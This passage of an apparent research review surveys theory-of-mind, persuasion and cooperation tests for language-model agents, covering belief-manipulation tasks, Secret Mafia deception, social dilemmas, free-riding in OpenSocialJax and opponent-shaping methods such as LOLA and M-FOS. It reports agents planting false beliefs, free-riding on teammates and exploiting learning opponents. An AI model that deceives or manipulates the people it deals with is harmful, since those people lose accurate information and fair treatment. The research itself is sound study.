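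In the other 19 cases, someone's outdated information makes an easier plan seem possible, so the model has to take that person's point of view. Gemini solved all 19, Qwen3.5-27B solved 13, and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 10 each. These cases are much closer to a test of functional theory of mind, but they come from only six tasks.

Researchers can answer this objection by supplying the correct beliefs and seeing what changes. A model that then succeeds had trouble working out the beliefs or keeping track of them while it planned, and one that still fails has trouble with planning or execution. In the simplest household decision, the six models had to name the place where a given person would go to fetch an object. They were right 67–88% of the time without help. With the beliefs supplied, five of them got all 218 answers right and the sixth got 216.

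Results on calendar planning were more mixed. On 335 matched plans, Claude found the optimal one 232 times unaided, 259 times with the beliefs supplied in sentences and 283 times with the beliefs supplied as symbols. The symbols removed about half of its failures, and the rest must come from the scheduling itself. But the sentences and symbols contain the same beliefs, so some of the improvement with symbols probably comes from a more convenient layout. Neither version helped Qwen3.5-9B.

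The houses are a better test of functional theory of mind, because beliefs matter more there. A simple script that gave instructions based on what each person believed completed 42 of the 43 tasks. A script that used the objects' true locations completed only 13, since telling an uninformed person to fetch something from a place where they don't expect it often achieves nothing. When the models were given the beliefs, Qwen3.5-27B went from completing 22 of 40 tasks to 30, while Qwen3.5-9B went from two to one. Qwen3.5-9B had answered questions about single decisions almost perfectly, but in 35 of its 40 attempts it sent people exploring and never gave anybody a job, so it didn't reach the decisions where that ability could have helped.

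Supplying the beliefs separates the two skills, as long as the task requires beliefs. An overall success rate can't separate them, so Claude's 67.9% shouldn't be read as a measure of how well it uses what it knows about other people.

### Changing what others believe

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne test by requiring the model to give Sally a false belief. The model can move objects and move people in and out of rooms, but it cannot persuade anyone by talking to them. To make Sally wrong about where the marble is, for example, it might bring her into the room while the marble is in the basket, send her out and then move the marble to the box.

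The test set 120 goals, each in five settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks. Some goals combined up to three beliefs, or involved what one person believes about another's belief. Forty people who had passed two easy practice tasks also took part, using a click-and-drag version. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants.

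Each task had a matching question version, in which the model read a story whose events achieved the goal and had to answer every question about it correctly. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84% of the question versions and 34% of the acting versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 81% of the question versions and 48% of the acting versions. Both models were much better at working out what people would believe after a series of events than at finding a series of events that would lead people to a given belief, which is partly a planning problem.

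GPT-5 passed 77% of the tasks as questions and 80% by acting, so it had closed the gap. It completed 74 tasks by acting after failing them as questions. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may help them with tasks that require acting. Another possible reason is that an agent can choose a simple route to the goal, whereas the question version has a fixed story.

People and models were both better at creating true beliefs than false ones, because creating a false belief requires hiding something. The models' results varied more between settings than people's did, even though the settings, such as a hospital or a wedding, shared the same logic. This suggests that wording affected the models' performance. The other characters always obeyed and had no aims of their own, so success in this test does not show that models can manage people who might resist.

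In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) made the other character a second agent that makes its own decisions. In their benchmark, MOSAIC, two agents move around a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. The first agent knows which box has the reward and must either guide the second agent to it or mislead it. Over ten rounds, the agents can move, turn, look and show facial expressions, and in three they also talk. At the end, whichever box the second agent has come closer to opens.

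The researchers crossed the two aims with two levels of instruction. At one level, the first agent acts on its own preferences without considering how its partner will interpret them. At the other, it has to model the partner's beliefs and try to influence them. They tested 11 open models that take both images and text, each with at most 15 billion parameters, and ran 50 games per model in each of the four conditions.

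The instruction to model the partner made no reliable difference. Many of the models sent no clear signals, and some barely moved. Qwen3-VL-4B moved clearly, but it went towards the reward even in the two competitive conditions, where the goal was to keep its partner away from the reward. Its movements there scored 0.82 and 0.72 on a scale where 1 means always towards the reward and negative values mean misdirection. InternVL3.5-14B gave good guidance when it was supposed to help, but the second agent's choices were almost unrelated to its signals.

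A hybrid system with a hand-built module for tracking beliefs got the expected results in all four conditions, so the task is possible. Its success at deception is harder to interpret, because the second agent usually went to the wrong box even though the first agent's movements and gaze still pointed mostly towards the right one. The second agent may therefore have distrusted accurate signals instead of following false ones.

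Yan and colleagues tested no people and none of the leading commercial models. Steering a body through a 3D room is itself difficult for small models, and MOSAIC has no condition that removes this difficulty but keeps the social part. The results show that these small models cannot turn a social aim into coordinated behaviour, but not which step is missing.

### Competitions between agents

The largest collection of play between language-model agents comes from a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. *MINDGAMES* (2026), by the organisers and participants, describes 944 agents from 76 teams and 29,571 games. The competition used four games:

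- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields.
- In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the players can talk before each decision.
- In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate has to guess which words on the board it refers to.
- In Secret Mafia, a hidden minority tries to eliminate the others, who vote on whom to throw out.

Each game rewards some form of theory of mind. A good Codenames clue, for example, depends on what the teammate will associate with it. But a large share of the results depended on avoiding basic errors. In the final stage, 38.6% of Codenames games ended because of an illegal clue, typically one that used a word on the board. At least one error occurred in 50.3% of Secret Mafia games, such as an attempt to protect a player who was already out. An agent could rise in the Mafia ranking because its opponents made errors,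 so that ranking is weak evidence of skill at deception. Errors occurred in 8.5% of Colonel Blotto games and in no prisoner's dilemma games, so the rankings for those two games are easier to trust.

Training and system design could outweigh model size. Qwen3-8B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning, won the open division for the first three games, ahead of a prompted GPT-5. Another team gave an untrained model a memory and deduction module for Secret Mafia, and its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. The win rate rose to 45% only after the team trained the model on a stronger model's games, so explicit notes about other players evidently don't help a model that hasn't learned to use them.

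Winning doesn't require much theory of mind either. A network with 6.8 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Qwen3-8B, won 78.4% of its Colonel Blotto games. During training it learned from choices made by language models, but it played without one.

A model can also lose for reasons other than a poor understanding of its opponent. Several teams found their models reluctant to lie outright as members of the Mafia, which *MINDGAMES* attributes to developers having trained the models on human preferences. A model that correctly identifies exactly what the villagers believe but doesn't deceive them has high regret in this game, so it scores badly on functional theory of mind as Riemer and colleagues define it.

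## Social dilemmas played without further training

A player who can predict what others will do must still decide whether to cooperate with them. Researchers have put many frozen models into social dilemmas and recorded their choices. A model may reciprocate, cooperating only as long as its partner does, or it may cooperate regardless of what its partner does. Two unconditional cooperators playing each other look like two reciprocators, so the most informative experiments change the partner or the payoffs and check whether the model's choices change.

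### After a single defection

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4 and four other models from 2022 and 2023 in ten-round games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got nothing. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected for the rest of the game in nearly all versions of the prompt, which varied in wording, labels and units.

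This lack of forgiveness raises the score against a partner who never retaliates. GPT-4 got nothing in the first round and 10 points in each of the others, for a total of 90. It would have scored 72 by going straight back to cooperation. When GPT-4 was told the partner's strategy in advance, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns the maximum of 95. When it was told instead that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began cooperating again. GPT-4 did respond to its partner, but the first defection affected its play more than all the partner's later moves.

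In the Battle of the Sexes, both players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. A match gives 10 points to the player who prefers that option and 7 to the other, and a mismatch gives nothing. Against a partner who alternated between the options, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time and so matched only in every second round. That earns 50 points in ten rounds, compared with 85 for taking turns. GPT-4 could predict the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards but did not adapt to it, so it had literal but not functional theory of mind here.

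Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, and it started taking turns from round 5. They also had 195 people play against GPT-4 with or without this step. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often and earned more when GPT-4 predicted first. In the prisoner's dilemma, the step slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no clear difference to people's scores.

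*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) had three models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against partners who defected at different rates, and found that the models were more cooperative than people overall. The difference from GPT-4's harsh play could come from the models, the prompts or the partners, so neither result describes language models in general.

A much larger comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), shows how far models differ. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with neutral labels for the moves. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, depending on what their partner did in the previous round.

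| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first three models reciprocate. GPT-5 Nano tends to defect regardless of its partner's moves, and Llama cooperates slightly more with partners who have just defected. Some partners copied the model's earlier moves, which can make a model look more responsive than it is. But other partners always cooperated or always defected, and a gap of 88 points is probably too large for copying alone to explain.

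The reciprocators differ in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, whereas people typically do so 10–20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Its cooperation apparently depended on whether more rounds remained, as well as on the partner's past moves.

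Affonso also reports that overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison is less reliable because the strongest models faced only scripted partners, with one game per combination, while the cheaper ones also played each other, so part of the difference may come from the partners. A model's cooperation rate was also a poor guide to its successor's. The rate fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

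### Changing the rules so that cooperation pays

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the rules of social dilemmas to test whether models respond to incentives. It covered six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points in four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. When each game had only one round, all the models except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time.

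The researchers then added one of four mechanisms, each of which makes cooperation an equilibrium even for purely selfish players:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round but can see how a new partner has played before.
- Mediation: players can let a mediator choose their move, and everyone knows the mediator's rule.
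- Contract: players can agree in advance to pay each other for particular moves.

In the prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the other player does not delegate, delegating and defecting earn the same, so a selfish player never does worse by delegating. A contract that makes each defector give the other player 2 points rewards cooperation more directly, because cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

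The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. The next table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that they achieved, from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
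|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' own records | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with records of partners' partners too | 0.23 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The same models that defected in a single round cooperated when the rules made it worthwhile, and their written reasoning was mostly about their own score. This is good evidence that they respond to incentives, at least when prompted to. Each combination of models played only three times, but the averages cover many combinations.

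Reciprocity was weaker when partners kept changing. Under the reputation mechanisms, models cooperated less with a player who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. They punished defectors by defecting against them at rates of 80–100%. A shorter expected game increased cooperation under these mechanisms, although in theory it should reduce it.

Under repetition, changing the probability of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 made no difference. Theory predicts this result, so it need not reflect habit. By the same calculation as for tit-for-tat, cooperating with a partner who never forgives a defection does at least as well as defecting in this game whenever the probability is at least one half, and all the values tested were above that. Testing probabilities below one half would be more informative.

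### Contributing when there is nothing to gain

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) included such a limit in its experiment, and most of the models ignored it. The experiment used a game modelled on climate negotiations. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. Everyone keeps what they have left if the pool reaches 120; otherwise, they all lose it with probability p.

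Each player's equal share of the target is 20 units. When p is 0.1, players keep an average of 36 units each if nobody contributes and 20 if everyone contributes an equal share. When p is 0.9, they keep an average of 4 units if nobody contributes and 20 if everyone does. The two options give the same average payoff at p = 0.5, so a group that wants the highest average payoff should contribute nothing when p is lower and 20 units each when p is higher.

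The researchers ran 3,950 games with five inexpensive or non-reasoning models, one from each of five developers. In groups of copies of a single model, four of the five models contributed roughly 20 units each at every positive level of risk. People had played this game in an earlier study, where half of the groups collected enough when the risk was 0.9 and none did when it was 0.1.

Although a very cautious player might contribute 20 units to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything, caution can't explain contributions when the risk is zero, or when the pool has already reached the target or can no longer reach it. The table gives the average number of units each player contributed in these situations. In the last two columns, one model plays with five scripted partners, and the average includes only what the model contributes after the outcome is certain.

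| Model | Zero risk | Zero risk, selfish goal stated | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

The original prompt did not specify a goal for the player. It did state that the group "must" reach the target, but replacing such wording with neutral terms made little difference at zero risk. Adding that only the player's own payoff mattered made three of the models contribute much less. The models in *CoopEval* were given a selfish goal from the start, which may be one reason they defected so readily in single rounds. Many models seem to contribute an equal share when given no goal.

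Even when the models were given a selfish goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted its contributions to the level of risk as it should in theory, contributing 7.7 units at a risk of 0.1 and 20.1 at 0.9. When asked separately during the original version of the game, three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly identified the better strategy and changed their answer with the risk, but their contributions stayed the same. This resembles the gap between knowing and doing in the bandit experiments, though a cautious player could also answer correctly about average payoffs and still prefer to contribute.

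The study's title fits the models' response to risk better than their response to other players. For four of the models, the type of scripted partner explained 69–92% of the variation in contributions, while risk explained at most 5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped contributing once the outcome was certain. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when it played with five copies of Grok 4.20, which contributed generously. But none of the models consistently found the best response. They played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best response happened to be the equal share.

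A strategy that works in a group of identical models can fail in a mixed group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 2 units in almost every round, and groups of six copies always reached the target exactly. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of five copies of Gemini and one of Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection, as *CoopEval* did, but in their game it could make the group worse off. Players in the same group face the same risk, so whoever contributes least earns most, whether or not the group succeeds. In a population of six players, selection therefore favoured Qwen. At a risk of 0.9, groups chosen by selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups made up of copies of one randomly picked model. In a population of 30, where players are grouped with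 many different players, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Whether selection rewards cooperation therefore depends on the rules of the game and on which players are grouped together.

### Hypothetical Minds: a built-in theory of mind

GPT-4 took turns more readily after predicting its partner's move, and a harness can make such predictions a permanent part of an agent. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent of this kind around GPT-4. Its theory-of-mind module works in five steps:

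1. The model reads a record of another player's behaviour and proposes a hypothesis about that player's strategy, such as "always plays rock".
2. It predicts the player's next move from the new hypothesis and, separately, from each of the five best earlier ones.
3. When the move comes, the program gives each hypothesis a reward r of +1 for a correct prediction or −1 for a wrong one. It then updates the hypothesis's value V to V + 0.3 × (r − V).
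4. The agent accepts a hypothesis when its value reaches 0.7 and keeps it as long as the value stays above that level. Until then, it relies on its newest hypothesis, and the model sees the best earlier ones when it proposes another.
5. The model plans how to play against the supposed strategy and sets short-term goals, which ordinary code turns into movements.

A hypothesis's value starts at 0 and, if every prediction is correct, rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. The agent accepts the hypothesis after the fourth correct prediction. One mistake then lowers the value to 0.23. Even a hypothesis with a perfect record falls to 0.4 after a single mistake, so the agent quickly reconsiders when a partner changes strategy.

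Cross and colleagues tested the agent in Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer grid worlds where agents face unfamiliar partners. They used four environments with a total of 30 scenarios and ran each scenario five times. In a two-player version of rock, paper, scissors, the agent did better than every other agent in all nine scenarios. It earned little until it accepted a hypothesis, and then it earned consistently high rewards. It also came first in every cooking scenario, where two players share a kitchen, and in six of the eight scenarios with eight players.

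The GPT-4 agent came first in only half of the ten prisoner's dilemma scenarios. OPRE, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to choose among responses to other players, earned more overall. A simple fixed strategy can do well in that game without working out what the partner is doing. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE also collected resources more efficiently, while the GPT-4 agent often walked across the map for resources that were available nearby. In two scenarios, the GPT-4 agent defected against partners who had started by defecting, which made them switch to conditional cooperation. The switch benefited the agent, but the partners were following a fixed script that allowed for it.

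The clearest evidence for the module comes from the two-player rock, paper, scissors game, where the researchers removed parts of it. Asking GPT-4 to infer the opponent's strategy and choose a reply in separate requests worked better than asking for everything at once. Scoring the hypotheses improved the results further. Letting the model revise its best earlier hypotheses helped most against an opponent that always played the best reply to the agent's previous move. GPT-4 sometimes found the right hypothesis unaided, but not reliably.

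The module still depended on the model inside it, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B did much worse with the same harness. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams wrote harnesses for a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The organisers tested the agents in new versions of five text environments, such as haggling over prices or organising a strike. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline designed to act rationally. Agents did worse where they had to persuade others or discourage antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so overfitting may explain some of the poor results.

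### Hidden rules and a shared resource

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on a harder version of the same problem, in which they must also discover how the world works. In each of its two grid-world dilemmas, five agents play for their own points and cannot talk to each other or see each other's scores.

OpenCleanup is a version of Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only while the river is fairly clean. Each piece of waste has a colour and one of three shades, and agents have to lighten dark waste in stages before they can clear it. They make cleaning tools by picking up two basic tools in a particular order. Only seven of the 16 ordered pairs work, and the agents have to find out which ones and what each does. There are 57,657,600 possible sets of rules.

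In OpenHarvest, the apples are present from the start. An eaten apple can grow back only while there are others nearby, so a patch that agents strip bare stays empty for the rest of the trial. Apples come in five colours and three stages of ripeness, and hidden rules set how many points each kind is worth and how fast it grows back. The stage worth the most points isn't necessarily the one that regrows fastest.

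An episode consists of five trials of up to 400 steps each, all with the same map and rules. The harness records what each agent has learned about the rules and what it has seen others do. The agent also writes notes, which it condenses into a short list after each trial. Only this list and the harness's record carry over to the next trial, and the agent's weights never change.

The researchers checked that the games really were dilemmas by having GPT-6 Luna play both selfish and public-spirited roles. In OpenHarvest, an agent always earned more in the selfish role. In OpenCleanup, an agent earned more in the selfish role when the other four agents were public-spirited. But when the other four were selfish, it earned more by being public-spirited and cleaning, because without cleaning there are no apples.

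#### Teams of copies

In the main test, each team consisted of five copies of one model: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Qwen3.5-4B. Each model played only three episodes per game, with three different maps and sets of rules. The five trials in an episode aren't independent, so small differences between the models mean little.

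Nearly every team did better in the second trial of OpenCleanup than in the first. Claude's teams had been eating their first apple around step 157, but in later trials they managed it around step 47. After that, cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents. The researchers measured this with the effective number of cleaners,

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)

where s₁ to s₅ are the agents' shares of the cleaning. Equal shares give a value of 5. If one agent does 60% of the cleaning and the others 10% each, the value is 2.5. It fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, which was still learning to use the tools.

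Having fewer cleaners can be a sensible division of labour. In the teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, total cleaning and rewards stayed high. In the teams of both GPT-6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agents cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

The agents' notes help explain how this happened. After the second trial, one copy of GPT-6 Luna recorded that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river. In the same trial, another copy had cleared 49 cells and eaten nothing. A GPT-6 Sol agent noted that three teammates had been working on the waste and concluded, "Let them handle most cleaning while I harvest." Agents like these had evidently formed expectations about particular teammates and used these to choose their own actions. But each agent saw only its own apples, so it could easily credit its success to harvesting and overlook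 the cleaning that had made the apples grow.

In OpenHarvest, every team ran out of apples before the end of every trial, but Claude's teams lasted much longer than the others. They made better use of what they knew, although the table shows that they were not much better informed.

| Model | Point values known by trial 5 | Apples eaten at the best stage | Points per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
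| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |

An agent may have good reason to eat an apple too early, because a rival may take it first. The low percentages therefore reflect competition as well as a failure to use knowledge.

Claude's restraint also weakened with experience. After the first trial, one agent wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." The orchard lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in each trial after that. From the third trial on, almost all of Claude's agents concluded that restraint didn't benefit them, because the others would strip the patches anyway. The agents didn't know that the others were copies of the same model, and they had no way to make promises or agreements.

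#### Mixed teams

The researchers also ran both games, again for three episodes each, with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash playing together. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any team made up of copies of one model, except Claude's. The agents that cleaned least gained most, while Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself.

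Guo and colleagues describe this as a cooperative agent giving up some of its own reward for the public good. One of Claude's notes fits that description: Claude observed that agent D never cleaned, then assigned itself a cleaning job. But a selfish agent might have done the same, since someone has to clean before anyone can eat. To distinguish the two, the experiment would have to show how much reward Claude could have received by cleaning less, and it didn't test this.

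In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, though it still waited for them to reach their most valuable stage. Its rewards fell to the level of the other models, and the mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as the teams without Claude. Claude wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others." In another episode, it had tried using the game's beam to send the worst offender back to its starting point, but reported that this didn't stop that agent.

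Claude's restraint depended on what the others did, and the reason it wrote in its notes matches the change in its play. Like the notes in ARC-AGI-3, these can influence later play but may omit the real reason for a choice, and only some of them were published. Editing a note, for example to say that the others leave three apples, would again be a stronger test.

### Why observed play does not predict trained play

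A frozen model's choices reveal its prior for a particular game, prompt and set of partners. Training on the rewards could preserve or reverse that behaviour. In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, for example, defection always earns more than cooperation. If Claude Opus 4.6 trained on its own points and could see the round number, each update would tend to reduce its 57% rate of cooperation in that round. With partners who reciprocate, the rewards in earlier rounds could instead strengthen cooperation. A model like GPT-5 Nano cooperates so rarely that training would produce few examples of what cooperation can earn.

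The simulations of selection don't show what these models would learn from the outcomes either. They make some frozen models more common and others rarer, but each model keeps the same policy. The changes between trials in OpenSocialJax are in-context adaptation and disappear when the notes are removed. Only an experiment that updates the weights can show what the models would learn. Small models trained on their own rewards have often drifted towards greedy play.

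## Opponent shaping and what its methods assume

Researchers developed opponent shaping with agents that had no pretrained knowledge, years before anyone tried it on language models. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, such an agent's whole policy can consist of five numbers: its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With policies this small, researchers can calculate exactly how a change in one player's policy alters what the other learns.

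### Why naive learners end up defecting

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of naive learners from random starting policies. Each player scored −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, that player scored 0 and the other scored −3. The pairs ended with an average score of −1.98 per round, so they defected almost all the time.

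In this game, cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. Whether it raises the player's total score over time depends on how the other player responds. Suppose each player reacts only to the other's last move, and let r be the amount by which cooperating raises the probability that the other player cooperates in the next round. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, and a player who ignores the past has r = 0. Cooperating then loses 1 point now and gains an expected 2γr from the next round, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.96, the value that Foerster and colleagues used, the gain exceeds the loss only if r is above 0.52.

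A random policy rarely reciprocates enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so each update makes both players defect more. This removes any reciprocity they started with and makes cooperation even less worthwhile.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) proves a similar result for groups of learners that almost never forgive a defection. If the members reciprocate enough at the start, every learning step moves them all towards tit-for-tat, and if they reciprocate too little, they all move towards constant defection. The tit-for-tat half does not cover agents that can also learn to forgive, but the result still shows why a prior could matter. In Affonso's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's responses to its partner's last move correspond to an r of about 0.88, so two copies of it would start well above the threshold in a game with the payoffs above.

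### LOLA: looking one update ahead

The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), changes what an agent maximises. Let θ₁ be the agent's weights, θ₂ the opponent's weights, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase its return after the opponent's next update:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

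Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η is the size of the opponent's learning step. For small steps, this leads to the following change in θ₁, where δ is the agent's own step size:

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent gains when the opponent's weights change, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's own weights affect the opponent's next step. That step is a first derivative, so calculating the agent's effect on it requires a second derivative.

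In the example above, the opponent gains 2γr − 1 by cooperating, where r is now the agent's own reciprocity. If the agent increases r, the opponent's next update favours cooperation more, and the agent gains 2 points each extra time the opponent cooperates. The second term therefore pushes the agent towards reciprocity even if neither player reciprocates yet.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%. When they had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games, they averaged −1.17. Nobody had programmed tit-for-tat into them, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that it surprised the researchers.

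To calculate the update, the agent needs the opponent's weights, rewards, learning rule and step size. Foerster and colleagues removed one of these requirements by fitting a model of the opponent to its observed actions. They tested this in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move around a small grid. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's weights and about 60% when they used fitted models. Naive learners ignored the colours. Even though the networks had only 32 recurrent units, an agent cannot recover their exact weights from observed actions, because many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

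Estimates of second derivatives from sampled play are also very noisy, as Garcia Segura and colleagues point out. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. This did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but was disastrous in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or go straight. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) gave both players −100 for a crash, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −86 because each went straight to teach the other to swerve.

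Later researchers fixed parts of the method. *COLA* looks for update rules that stay consistent when both players shape each other, and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) makes the update depend less on how a network represents its policy. Both still differentiate through the opponent's learning.

### M-FOS and SHAPER: learning as one long game

Lu and colleagues avoided these derivatives with a method called model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS). It treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a game in its own right, the meta-game, and each step of the meta-game is a full episode of the original one:

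1. Both agents play an episode with their current policies.
2. The opponent updates its policy with its usual learning rule.
3. The M-FOS agent's meta-policy, a separate network, chooses the policy that the agent will use in the next episode.
4. After a series of such episodes (100 in the prisoner's dilemma), an ordinary algorithm such as PPO adjusts the meta-policy to increase the total reward over the whole series.

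A move that loses points in episode 3 can thus earn credit for making the opponent more cooperative in episode 50. The agent doesn't need a formula for the opponent's learning rule, because it can observe that rule's effects. But it has to watch many opponents learn from scratch, which is easy only when the opponents are small and the experimenter can restart them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14, less than it would have got by always defecting. The M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until its opponent had become cooperative, then alternated between exploiting it and defecting outright. The naive learner's updates were too small to keep up with these changes. LOLA scored only −1.30 against the same kind of learner, which scored −1.52.

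M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but Lu and colleagues reported only the result from the better of two training algorithms for each pairing. M-FOS won when they trained it with a genetic algorithm, which tries many random variations of the meta-policy and keeps the best. When they trained it with PPO, the two methods tied at about −1.02.

When two M-FOS agents trained together, they mostly arrived at tit-for-tat, with an average reward of −1.01. To get this result, Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with M-FOS agents. Training two M-FOS agents together from the start is naive learning at a higher level, and the outcome depends heavily on the agents' starting points.

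In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS reads both players' policies directly. That is impossible with larger networks, so in the Coin Game it observes the previous episode's play instead. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, worked out what an agent has to remember in such cases. They distinguish two kinds of memory:

- History is what has happened so far within the current episode. An agent needs it to punish a defection in the previous round.
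- Context is what has happened across episodes, including how the opponent's behaviour has changed after each of its updates. An agent needs it to notice that the opponent is learning, or has stopped.

M-FOS uses separate networks for the two kinds. Khan and colleagues' SHAPER uses a single recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes and resets only after the whole series. They train it with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and move towards the changes that earn more reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues' ShapeLLM applies the same distinction to language models.

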